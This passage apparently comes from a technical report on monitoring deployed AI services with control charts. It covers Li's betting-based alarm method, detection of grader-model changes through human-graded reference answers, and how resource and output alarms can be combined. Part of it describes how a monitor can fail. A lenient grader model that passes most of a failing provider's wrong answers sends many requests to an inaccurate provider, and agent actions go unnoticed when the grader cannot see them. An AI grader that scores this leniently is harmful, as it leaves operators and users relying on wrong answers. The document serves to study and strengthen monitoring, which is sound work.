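CUSUM avoids the problem by controlling the average time between false alarms. Li's method instead limits the chance of ever having one. It resembles a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores have fallen. After each score gₙ, the gambler's wealth becomes

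Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × [1 + λₙ(q − gₙ)]

where q is the normal average score and λₙ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier scores. If the average is still q, every bet is fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anybody looks. With ten charts, a limit of 200 on each keeps the total chance at 5%.

The guarantee can slow detection, because the gambler may lose money during a long healthy period and must win it back before a fault can trigger the alarm. A CUSUM avoids this delay because it never falls below zero. For a service that runs for years, many operators would probably prefer the CUSUM's occasional false alarm to a slower response.

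### When the grader changes

If a model grades the answers, an update to the grader can look like a change in the product. According to *Agent Capsules* (2026), one of Anthropic's Claude models scored identical inputs about 0.17 lower than OpenAI's GPT-4o did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated grades from the same model typically varied by only 0.012 to 0.032, so switching graders would trigger an alarm on almost any chart.

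Li's remedy is a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The current grader regularly scores these answers, and a second chart monitors the gap between its scores and the human ones. The product can't affect those old answers, so any lasting change in the gap must come from the grader. When both charts raise an alarm within a set time of each other, the system attributes the alarms to the grader.

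In Li's tests, the system gave the correct verdict in all 60 runs with an unannounced change of model version and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter grading prompt. On a second dataset, it was correct in all 240 runs with a stricter grading prompt. However, if the product and the grader change at about the same time, the system identifies only the grader change, and an engineer might dismiss a real decline.

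A grader can also be biased from the start. In He and colleagues' simulations, random mistakes in 20% of grades made the system expensive, because it sent nearly all requests to its trusted fallback provider. Systematic leniency was more dangerous, because when the grader passed 90% of a failing provider's wrong answers, 37% of requests went to a provider below the required accuracy. Testing candidate providers on questions with known answers and independently checking 5% of live answers reduced that share to 7%.

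### Combining output and resource alarms

The two kinds of chart detect largely different failures. In this table, the costs come from Li's prices for short answers, and the delays from the earlier examples:

| | Resource chart | Output chart |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one reading | Close to zero | About $0.0016 with a model as grader, far more with a person |
| Typical delay | About 100 seconds for a shift of one standard deviation, with CUSUM | 2.5 hours for a fall from 90% to 80%, grading one answer every 100 seconds |
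| Crashes and slowdowns | Often detectable | Mostly missed, because a crashed server gives no answers and a slow one may still give good ones |
| Wrong answers | Rarely detectable | Detectable on the tasks that the operator grades |
| Unwanted actions by agents | Only if they use unusual resources | Only if the grader sees the actions and knows which ones were allowed |

An alert rule that requires both charts to agree would miss most crashes and most silent quality failures. Adding accuracy to a T² chart doesn't work well either, because grades arrive much later than resource readings and single results are far from normally distributed.

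A simple alternative is to divide the permitted false alarms between the resource charts and the output charts. An operator who accepts one false alarm a week can set each group to give one every two weeks.

Operators can also use resource alarms to set how many answers they grade. Clear emergencies such as a dead server would still alert an engineer immediately, but a moderate T² alarm would only raise the grading rate, say from 1% to 20% of requests for 15 minutes. At one request a second, collecting the 90 graded answers needed to detect a fall to 80% would take seven and a half minutes instead of two and a half hours.

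One false resource alarm a day would then add about 170 graded answers, costing roughly 27 cents. The output chart would also give false alarms slightly more often, about every 3.7 days instead of every 4.4. The operator should pick the extra answers at random, because grading only the slowest requests would probably select harder questions and make accuracy appear to fall. Li's system also raises its grading rate, but in response to earlier grades instead of resource metrics.

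No published experiment appears to have measured whether resource and output charts work better together. *State of the AI* describes a similar combination in a radiology department, where staff receive automatic alerts about technical failures and high memory use and check for drift every week with tools that include control charts. FACET also uses latency and availability to choose a provider. Neither study compares the combination with each kind of monitoring alone or reports a joint false-alarm rate.
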